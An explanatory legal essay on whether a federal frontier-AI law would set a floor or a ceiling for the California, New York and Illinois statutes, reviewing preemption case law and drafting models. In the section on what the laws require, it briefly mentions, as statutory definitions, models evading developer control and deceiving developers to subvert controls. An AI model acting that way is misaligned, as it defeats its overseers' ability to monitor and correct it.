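# Federal Preemption and State AI Laws: Should a National Framework Be a Minimum or a Maximum?

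## Federal and state power over AI developers

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate the same company. Where their laws conflict, a valid federal law displaces the state law, an effect called preemption. Preemption has become a pressing issue for artificial intelligence because California, New York and Illinois have each enacted safety rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, while Congress has enacted none. If Congress adopts a national rule, it will have to decide what happens to the state laws.

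The federal Constitution has long set a minimum for civil liberties. Every state must respect the federal right against unreasonable searches, for example, but a state court may interpret its own state's constitution to protect people further. A national AI rule could work the same way, as a federal minimum (or "floor") that states may exceed but not weaken. It could also be a federal maximum (a "ceiling"), which states may neither weaken nor exceed, so that one set of duties applies nationwide.

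### Where the two governments get their power

States have a general authority, called the police power, to legislate for health, safety and welfare. They use it to license doctors, set speed limits, write building codes and define most crimes. A state legislature does not need specific authorization from the federal Constitution to pass such laws, but the laws must not violate the state's own constitution, the federal Constitution or a valid federal law.

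Unlike the states, Congress must base every statute on one of its enumerated powers, the subjects on which the Constitution lets it legislate. Article I lists most of them, including taxing, raising armies, granting patents and regulating commerce among the states. The commerce power supports most modern business regulation, and a company that sells access to the same AI model in all fifty states falls well within it. Disputes about a federal AI law therefore tend to be much more about what Congress may do to the states than about whether it may regulate the companies.

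Two passages of the Constitution govern the relation between these powers. The Tenth Amendment provides that powers which the Constitution neither gives to the United States nor denies to the states are "reserved to the States respectively, or to the people". This confirms that Congress has only the powers it was given. People sometimes think the amendment protects state laws in general, but it does not protect them from a valid federal statute on a subject the Constitution gave to Congress, such as interstate commerce.

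The other passage is the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI. It makes the Constitution, federal laws made "in Pursuance" of it and the nation's treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and it requires state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. Because the clause covers only federal laws made in pursuance of the Constitution, a statute that exceeds Congress's powers does not displace state law. Congress can state explicitly that a statute displaces state law, and courts can also infer displacement from what the statute does.

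### One incident, two deadlines

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a powerful AI model (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does), and people are hurt as a result, but no further danger is imminent. California gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report the incident to the state. From January 2027, New York allows 72 hours. Both rules may stand because neither state outranks the other and a company can obey both by filing two reports within three days.

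Congress could enact a 15-day reporting deadline for the whole country, as a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 proposes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). If that deadline were a minimum, New York could still require a report within 72 hours. If it were a maximum, it would override New York's deadline, and state officials might wait twelve days longer for information they had judged urgent.

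Whether both deadlines can legally stand depends mostly on what Congress writes. Deciding whether they should is a policy question that requires weighing the value of an earlier warning against the burden of answering to several governments at once, and judging who is more likely to choose the right deadline.

### The state frontier laws and whom they cover

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, then signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes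 that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement.

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendment became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with a text that follows California's law almost clause by clause. Illinois came third, in July 2026, with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Where the California and New York laws differed, Illinois legislators generally chose the stronger provision, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*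 (2026).

All three laws, called the state frontier laws here, apply to developers of frontier models. The statutes define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single additions or multiplications), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

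The threshold is a stand-in for capability, and the California legislature recognised that it may become outdated. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws don't cover a hospital that uses a chatbot or a start-up that builds an app on another company's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes this point about New York, and the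 definitions in the other two states have the same effect.

The laws' geographic limits, by contrast, exclude almost no developers. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, while California's and Illinois's laws set no general minimum for activity in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover any major frontier developer in the world, since people in these states can use its models.

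### What the laws require

The duties in all three statutes center on catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form. The statutes do not cover biased hiring software or invasions of privacy.

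A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and decides whether to release a model. The states do not prescribe those decisions, and the developer sets its own risk thresholds. However, it breaks the law if it does not follow its published framework. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

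Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day they release it. Every report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers also send the state regular, nonpublic summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

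The laws' incident-reporting requirements are narrower than they sound. A "critical safety incident" covers stolen or altered weights, or a loss of control, only where death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone would not trigger the reporting deadline in any of the three states.

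| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having grounds to believe that an incident occurred |
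| Report due if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

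The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which may be well before an internal investigation ends.

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting and monthly updates on what the company has done about a complaint. The RAISE Act has no comparable provisions.

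Only Illinois requires an audit. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside review from earlier drafts of their laws. Developers in those two states need only disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, as well as payment that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and disclosure rules, not whether its models are safe. The public and the state receive a redacted report, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full one.

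Each state's attorney general enforces the civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers, even though smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. The penalties are modest. A first penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large, and the biggest developers earn many times that threshold. New York and Illinois also require registration and fine a large developer $1,000 a day if it fails to file a statement of its ownership and contacts.

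The three laws already defer to federal rules in some cases. California's SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Each law also lets state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require comparable audits. A federal 15-day reporting deadline could meet the equivalence test in California but would be unlikely to do so in New York or Illinois.

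Two of the states have also set a maximum for their local governments. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state. Cities are in a weaker legal position than states, so these provisions don't determine what Congress should do, but they show that legislators who want strict rules may also want a single set of them.

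### No federal override as of December 2026

Congress has not enacted any statute that displaces these laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not itself remove any of them. The bipartisan draft of June 2026 would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. On December 7, 2026, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treated a federal standard as a possible result of the midterm elections, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January.

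The states have meanwhile gone ahead. New York has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Lawyers who advise the companies, including Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describe an emerging patchwork. DLA Piper sees the same three statutes as an emerging national standard in all but name, since a report that one state forces a company to publish can be read everywhere. Both are partly right. The frameworks and transparency reports are close to uniform, so a company can largely write them once. The deadlines, audit and registration duties differ by state, and from January 1, 2027, a developer with users in all three states will in practice have to meet the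 72-hour deadline.

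## When federal law overrides state law

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, courts will have to decide which state rules survive it. They recognize three kinds of preemption. In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly states which state laws it displaces. In field preemption, courts infer that Congress left no room for state rules on an entire subject. In conflict preemption, courts infer that a particular state law is displaced, either because a company cannot obey both laws (impossibility) or because the state law frustrates the purpose of the federal one (obstacle).

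Whether a state can go further than Congress depends on the kind of preemption. Impossibility preemption seldom blocks a stricter state law, because a company that meets the stricter rule usually meets the federal one too. Field preemption displaces stricter and weaker state laws alike. Whether a stricter law survives obstacle preemption depends on why Congress chose its level of regulation, and under an express preemption clause, on the clause's wording.

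### Express preemption and the word "requirement"

Express preemption clauses often bar states from imposing any "requirement" on a subject. The Supreme Court has read that word to include lawsuits as well as statutes and regulations.

The leading case is *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, from 1992. Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, and her husband sued cigarette makers for failing to warn her. A 1969 federal law prescribed a warning for cigarette packs and barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of packs that carried it. Although the law did not mention lawsuits, six justices agreed that it could bar them, because having to pay damages for omitting a warning pressures a company to add one, much as a statute would. The four justices in the lead opinion rejected claims that the advertising should have carried more warnings,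 but allowed claims that the companies had lied or broken express promises, because the duty not to deceive people applies to every business and is not specific to smoking.

The Court extended this reasoning to product design in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after its most demanding review, and the statute barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held 8–1 that a jury verdict against the design would impose such a requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let a similar suit go ahead because the FDA had put that device through a much lighter review, checking mainly that it resembled an older product. The agency had therefore set no requirement for the device itself that a verdict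 could contradict.

The most recent case is the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was not likely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning. The federal pesticide statute bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Seven justices held that this clause defeated Durnell's claim. Monsanto had to use the approved label until the EPA accepted a new one, so Missouri could not make the company pay for using it.

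Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. She argued that the statute itself forbids labels that lack necessary warnings and that Missouri law demanded the same thing, so the state had added nothing. She pointed out that the EPA had once approved a Roundup label and then penalized Monsanto because the label did not warn users that the product could leak. The dissent treated the statute's general duty as the federal requirement, which a state can easily match, while the majority treated the agency's decision about one label as the requirement, which leaves a state almost nothing to add.

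Even a strong preemption clause overrides state law only on the subject it covers. The pesticide clause concerns labels and packaging, and Justice Kavanaugh noted for the majority that a state could still ban a pesticide outright. The majority also did not overrule the earlier cases the dissent relied on, which let states enforce duties identical to the federal ones and award damages for breaking them.

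Besides displacing the state frontier laws, a federal AI law that barred state "requirements" on catastrophic risk could therefore stop people injured in an AI-enabled attack from suing the developer for carelessness, even if no one in Congress had mentioned lawsuits. Its reach would probably depend on how closely the federal government examined each model. A law that only told companies to publish their own safety plans would look more like the light review in *Lohr* than the full approval in *Riegel*. Congress can also limit the effect with a savings clause, which specifies which state laws survive. As Duke University (2022) explains in a one-page guide, the effect of such a clause depends greatly on its exact wording.

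Congress can also expressly preempt state law without setting a federal standard. The ten-year moratorium that Congress dropped in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" and would not have created a federal rule to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

### Field preemption

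Courts rarely find that Congress has occupied a whole field, and the result depends heavily on how they define its boundaries. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), Arizona had made it a crime to break the federal rules on registering as a noncitizen, and argued that it was only helping to enforce federal law. The Supreme Court struck the provision down because Congress had built a comprehensive registration system that left no room even for complementary state rules. But the Court defined the field as alien registration rather than immigration as a whole, and it considered the other parts of Arizona's statute separately and let one of them stand.

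A state can regulate an industry even when federal law occupies part of the field, as California did with nuclear power. A 1976 California law blocked new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the country had an adequate way to dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that only the federal government regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants. States, however, had always decided whether they needed a new power plant and whether it made economic sense. California said it feared the cost of plants that might have to shut down when their waste had nowhere to go. The Court accepted this explanation and upheld the law, but added that an identical ban based on safety would have been invalid.

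That made the legislature's motive decisive, but the Supreme Court justices could not agree in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) on whether it should be. Virginia had banned uranium mining for decades. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit argued that the state's real concern was radiation from processing the ore, which federal law regulates. The Court upheld the ban six to three because the Atomic Energy Act leaves mining on private land to the states and gives the federal regulator authority only after the uranium leaves the ground.

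The six justices in the majority split evenly on the reasoning. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of them, held that field preemption depends on "what the State did, not why it did it" (quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, 2019). Justice Ginsburg, writing for the other three, thought his discussion of motive went further than the case required. The two opinions also gave different reasons why *Pacific Gas* did not control the result. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019), Gorsuch reasoned that building a nuclear plant comes close to core federal powers in a way that mining does not, while Ginsburg emphasized that Virginia's ban targeted mining alone. The three dissenters would have examined the state's motive. As SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* concluded, the decision gave no clear answer on the role of state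 purpose.

If Congress occupied the field of frontier AI safety, California, New York and Illinois could hardly defend their laws as economic measures, because those laws explicitly address catastrophic risk. A state law on electricity prices for data centers would probably stand, even if it slowed the training of large models.

### Impossibility

In its original form, impossibility was the simplest test. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), California barred avocados with less than 8 percent oil. Florida growers followed federal rules that judged ripeness by picking date, weight and size, and some fruit that passed the federal test failed California's. The Court found no impossibility because growers could meet both standards by leaving the avocados on the tree a little longer. The difference between the standards was not enough to displace California's.

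Later cases made the test easier for companies to meet. Gladys Mensing took a generic version of a stomach drug for several years and developed a severe movement disorder. She sued the makers under state law for inadequate warnings, but federal law required generic drugs to have the same label as the brand-name original. In *PLIVA v. Mensing*, in 2011, the manufacturers conceded that they could have asked the FDA for help in strengthening the label for all versions of the drug. Five justices held that federal law still overrode her claims, because the test was whether a company could do what state law required on its own, without the government's permission, and a generic maker could not.

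Makers of brand-name drugs can often strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change. For this reason, the Court let a patient sue a brand-name manufacturer in *Wyeth v. Levine*, two years before *PLIVA*. The *PLIVA* majority admitted that the difference would make little sense to patients, whose right to sue now depended on whether the pharmacist had given them the brand-name or the generic drug.

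A company can nearly always avoid a conflict between state and federal law by leaving the market. In 2013, in another generic drug case, the Court held that this does not count as a way to comply, because impossibility would otherwise never arise. A state therefore could not defeat an impossibility claim by arguing that an AI developer could stop serving its residents.

### Obstacles to the federal purpose

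Even when a company can obey both federal and state law, a court may strike down the state law for frustrating Congress's goals. This idea comes from *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). Pennsylvania required noncitizens to register every year, pay a fee and carry an identity card that police could demand to see. Congress then passed its own registration law without a card requirement, because it wanted a record of noncitizens without exposing law-abiding people to constant police checks. Noncitizens could easily have obeyed both laws, but the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's as an obstacle to the "full purposes and objectives of Congress".

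The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer for members of Congress, lists three ways the Court has found such obstacles. A state law may undermine a uniform federal system, exceed a limit that Congress meant as a maximum, or make it harder for people to use a federal right. In each case a judge must first decide what Congress wanted, and the two best-known modern decisions reached different results because the justices saw different purposes behind the federal rules.

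In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), five justices of the Supreme Court held that federal safety rules preempted a state-law claim that a car should have had an airbag. Alexis Geier had sued after crashing her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. The federal rules for that model year required only some of each manufacturer's cars to have automatic protection and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices. Her lawyers argued that this was a minimum that a state jury could raise. The majority concluded that a state duty to install airbags immediately would have upset the Department of Transportation's plan. The Department had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a gradual phase-in, partly because it feared that the public would turn against airbags if they came all at once.

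The statute in *Geier* also contained a savings clause, which provided that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law that judges develop through lawsuits. The Court held that this clause kept the statute's express preemption clause from barring the suit, but that the suit could still be preempted under the ordinary rules if it conflicted with federal law. A savings clause in a future federal AI law might therefore not protect state laws that conflict with that law.

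The Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine* nine years later. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, and the manufacturer argued that the approval struck a careful balance between risk and benefit, as the airbag rule had. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Congress had regulated drugs for seventy years, knew that patients were suing manufacturers in state courts, and had never enacted a preemption clause for prescription drugs. The majority therefore read federal approval as a minimum. The FDA had recently declared that such lawsuits interfered with its work, but the Court gave this little weight because the agency had announced the view without public comment and had reversed its earlier position.

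Together, the cases suggest that omitting a preemption clause from an AI law would be risky for Congress. A court would have to decide whether a figure such as 15 days was a minimum for developers or a settled compromise, based on the statute's structure and history.

### The dispute over the obstacle test

Several justices distrust the test for this reason. In *Wyeth*, Justice Thomas agreed that Levine should win but refused to consider purposes. He wrote that only the text of federal law can displace state law, and that judges who search for broader goals can find whatever they like. In *Virginia Uranium*, Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Kavanaugh, took a similar view. The Regulatory Review traces Gorsuch's skepticism to respect for the states' own choices and a fear that courts would take over Congress's power to legislate. Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan saw little reason to question the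 test, since the mining company lost under it.

The dispute returned in April 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* A Taliban operative working for a military contractor had set off a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured in the blast, sued the contractor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the man. A lower court held that federal wartime interests barred such suits. The justices voted 6–3 to set that ruling aside and send the case back. Justice Thomas wrote that preemption must rest on the Constitution or a valid statute, and that no significant conflict existed where the military had neither ordered nor authorized the contractor's conduct.

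Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, replied that preemption has never been limited to cases where a federal statute expressly overrides state law or where obeying both laws is impossible. He cited a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business with Burma. The Court struck it down in 2000 because it interfered with federal sanctions, even though companies could have obeyed both. But he too accepted that judges may not conduct a "freewheeling" search for tension between state laws and federal goals.

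The obstacle test remains the law, and lower courts must apply it. Eric Alexander (2026), writing on a blog for product liability lawyers, notes that the terms "conflict preemption" and "obstacle preemption" do not appear in the *Hencely* opinions, and suggests that the labels may matter less to the current Court. Given the votes, a developer asking today's justices to strike down a state AI law would do much better with a clause in a statute than with an argument about what Congress hoped to achieve.

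### The presumption against preemption

When the meaning of a federal law is in doubt, courts often interpret it in the states' favor. *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator*, a 1947 case about grain warehouses, established that courts assume Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The presumption can be overcome. In *Rice*, the Court found that Congress had clearly taken over most of the regulation of federally licensed warehouses, so the state lost much of its authority over them.

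The presumption against preemption has lost much of its force where Congress has written an express preemption clause. *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) concerned a Puerto Rico law that let the island's public utilities restructure their debts. The federal Bankruptcy Code expressly bars states from binding creditors to such arrangements without their consent. The Court held that when a statute contains an express preemption clause, judges should read its plain wording without presuming anything in the state's favor. Some lower courts still apply the presumption to express clauses that affect health and safety, reasoning that a bankruptcy case did not settle the matter. The majority in *Monsanto*, a health and safety case, did not mention the presumption.

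A preemption clause in a federal AI law would give companies text to rely on, and it would probably take away the states' advantage in any dispute over what that text means.

Without a preemption clause, the dispute would be over whether frontier AI is a traditional subject of state law. David Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) that most AI regulation falls comfortably within a state's authority over its residents' health and safety. A federal lawyer could reply that laws about biological weapons and cyberattacks are really about national security, and Alito argues in his *Hencely* dissent that the presumption against preemption does not apply to subjects the Constitution gives exclusively to the federal government. That reply seems weak against safety rules for private companies, because the *Hencely* majority let state negligence law apply to a contractor on a military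 base in a war zone, and a law requiring a software company to report accidents is much further from the conduct of war.

### Who can preempt

Congress is the main source of preemption, but federal agencies can also preempt state law when they act within powers that Congress gave them. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Federal Communications Commission had tried to impose its accounting rules for telephone equipment on the states, including for setting local rates. The Supreme Court rejected the attempt because Congress had reserved local service to the states. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power. An executive order also needs valid authority, so a president's preference for light regulation cannot displace state AI laws.

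*Monsanto* shows how far power delegated by Congress can extend. The pesticide clause protects requirements imposed "under" the statute. Because Congress chose that word instead of "by," the majority counted the EPA's decisions about individual labels as federal requirements. Congress could tell a federal agency to approve each AI developer's safety framework and use the same wording in a preemption clause. Approval of one company's framework might then override any different requirement Illinois or New York imposed on that company on the same subject, even if the agency had never issued a general rule.

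Thomas joined the majority but questioned whether agency decisions can preempt state law at all. He wrote that the Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties and laws, and that only Congress and the president acting together make laws. No other justice joined his opinion. The principle that valid agency rules can displace state law is well established, and he agreed that state law should probably not force companies to contradict such rules.

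### Four state laws and a 15-day deadline

The tests are easier to compare when applied to one hypothetical statute. Suppose Congress requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, and the act has no preemption clause or savings clause. One state requires a report to its own officials within 72 hours, and another allows 30 days. A third requires an annual independent audit, and a fourth prohibits developers from disclosing incident details.

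Express preemption does not apply because the act has no preemption clause. Field preemption is unlikely because a single reporting duty is far from a comprehensive system for regulating frontier AI. The act does not cover how developers test their models, protect them from theft or decide to release them. The companies could argue that the field is only incident reporting. That argument would be stronger if the act set detailed rules on forms, follow-up, confidentiality and penalties. If the argument succeeded, the 72-hour and 30-day rules and the ban on disclosure would be preempted, but the audit requirement would probably survive because it concerns a different subject.

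The 72-hour law passes the impossibility test because a developer that discovers an incident on Monday can report it to both governments by Thursday. The obstacle test is harder. If the act only requires a report "no later than" 15 days after discovery, it looks like the minimum in *Wyeth*, and the presumption against preemption favors the state. Suppose instead that the act's text or history showed that Congress had rejected a three-day deadline because hasty reports would be wrong or would alert attackers before the developer had closed the security hole. The companies could then argue that the 15 days were a deliberate balance, like the airbag rule in *Geier*. The state would answer that the developer still had the full 15 days to report to the federal agency. The extra paperwork would not decide the matter. In *Arizona*, as Alito recalled in *Hencely*, all the justices rejected the idea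 that a state law was invalid because it would bring federal officials unwanted calls and emails.

The 30-day law is weaker than the federal one, but it usually causes no conflict either. Developers don't have to wait 30 days, so they can file both reports on day 15. But the state cannot excuse a developer from its federal duty. If the state law declared that anyone who reported within 30 days had satisfied every legal obligation, the federal deadline would still apply, and a developer that relied on the declaration could face federal penalties.

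A state requirement for an annual audit adds to the federal duty without contradicting it. *Hencely* repeats an example from an earlier case. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling power, a state may still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the company can provide both. The lack of a federal audit requirement would not by itself mean that Congress had decided to bar states from requiring audits. In 1988 the Court rejected this kind of argument from oil companies, which claimed that Congress had meant to leave gasoline prices unregulated when it let federal controls expire. AI companies would have a better case if Congress had debated audits and voted them down. In *Arizona*, the Court struck down state criminal penalties for unauthorized immigrants who sought work, partly because Congress had considered such penalties and chosen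 to punish only employers. Justices who share Thomas's view of legislative history would give this argument little weight.

The ban on disclosure is the only one of the four that could make it impossible to obey both laws. If it covers reports to the federal agency, a developer must break one law or the other, and the state law gives way, but only to the extent of the conflict. If the federal report is confidential, the state could still prevent the developer from publishing the same details. A ban that let the developer file its report but stopped its employees from answering the agency's questions would probably fail the obstacle test, because it would defeat the purpose of the report.

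One more sentence in the act could reverse most of these results if it barred any state requirement on incident reporting "in addition to or different from" the act's own. A court would find the 72-hour law preempted without asking what Congress intended, and would probably find the 30-day law and the ban on disclosure preempted too. The main dispute would be over the audit, with the companies arguing that an auditor who checks incident reports is regulating incident reporting. The states could most likely still copy the 15-day deadline into their own law and enforce it with their own penalties, since an identical duty adds nothing to the federal one.

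## Minimum standards, maximum standards and what counts as stricter

A federal law that bars state requirements "in addition to or different from" its own sets a maximum. Congress has often written laws that set only a minimum and leave states free to go further, and it has occasionally barred state action while setting no federal rule. Buzbee (2008) notes in *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity* that federal minimums have been far more common than maximums.

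### How Congress writes a minimum

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets minimum standards by preventing employers from using the act as a defense for violating stricter state and local laws. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Relation to other laws*, nothing in the act "shall excuse noncompliance" with a state law or city ordinance that sets a higher minimum wage or a shorter maximum workweek. If the federal minimum were $8 an hour and a state required $15, an employer paying $8 would violate state law despite meeting the federal minimum. The act also preserves stricter state child-labor rules. A state could set a minimum wage of $6, but employers covered by the federal act would still owe $8.

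Section 116 of the Clean Air Act preserves states' right to limit air pollution, but where certain federal emission limits are in effect, a state may not "adopt or enforce" a limit that is "less stringent". The section makes an exception for moving sources such as new cars, which other provisions cover. Drinking water law is similar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption Language in Federal Environmental Statutes*, states may set their own standards until a federal one exists, and after that theirs must be at least as strict.

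Wages and emission limits are numbers, but privacy is harder to measure. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 governs how banks and other financial companies share customers' personal information. The U.S. Code's *Relation to State laws* preserves a state law unless it is "inconsistent" with the federal one, and a state law that gives any person greater protection does not count as inconsistent. Congress did not define greater protection and left a federal agency to decide which state laws provide it.

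The federal rules on medical privacy, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), define the comparison in detail. As the eCFR's *Preemption of State Law* shows, they start by displacing any state law that is "contrary" to a federal standard, and they define that word with the impossibility and obstacle tests. They then spare a contrary privacy law if it is "more stringent". A state law qualifies if it does at least one of the following:

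- forbids a disclosure that the federal rule would allow
- gives patients greater access to their own records, or a greater right to correct them
- gives patients more information about how others use their records and what rights they have
- narrows the permission that patients give for the use of their records, or strengthens the protections around it
- requires more detailed records of disclosures, or requires providers to keep them longer
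- protects the patient's privacy better in any other respect

The Department of Health and Human Services' *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* gives the example of a state that lets patients see their records sooner than the federal rule does. Under two exceptions to the first criterion, a state law does not count as more stringent for keeping information from the patient it concerns or from federal officials checking compliance. These are the disclosures the federal rule requires, so without the exceptions a state could have met the definition by forbidding them.

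### How Congress writes a maximum

The medical-device clause that defeated the lawsuit in *Riegel* bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. "In addition to" blocks stricter rules, and "different from" also blocks weaker rules and rules that take a different approach to safety, so states can enforce only requirements identical to the federal ones.

Even this maximum allows exceptions. Under the U.S. Code's *State and local requirements respecting devices*, a state may ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services to exempt a requirement because it is "more stringent" than the federal one. The Secretary may also exempt a requirement that compelling local conditions make necessary, as long as obeying it would not put the device in breach of federal law. A stricter state rule therefore has no force until a federal official approves it, whereas under a minimum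 it would need no approval.

Under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, preemption does not depend on how strict a state law is. The U.S. Code's *Preemption of authority over prices, routes, and service* bars states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline, so a state could not even copy a federal fare rule into its own law. The narrow exceptions include certain flights entirely within Alaska and a state's rights as the owner of an airport. Congress had just deregulated the industry, and the Congressional Research Service quotes its aim of ensuring that states "would not undo federal deregulation with regulation of their own".

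### Displacement without replacement

Congress removed most of its own controls on fares and stopped the states from adding theirs. Nash (2010) calls this arrangement *null preemption*, in which the federal government sets a "zero level" of regulation and bars states from filling the gap. The ten-year AI moratorium that Congress dropped in 2025 would have been a clear example.

A gap can also arise without any decision by Congress. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new cars unless they obtain a federal waiver. The EPA argued that it had no authority over greenhouse gas emissions from cars. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it did, the agency refused the states a waiver and for about two years issued no rule of its own.

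Nash thinks that having no regulation may sometimes be the best policy, but that the federal government should rarely make that choice for every state. One exception is where federal regulation would cost more than it is worth and state rules would impose heavy costs on other states. Air fares nearly fit this exception, since a state that capped the price of flights to Denver would also be regulating travel to Colorado.

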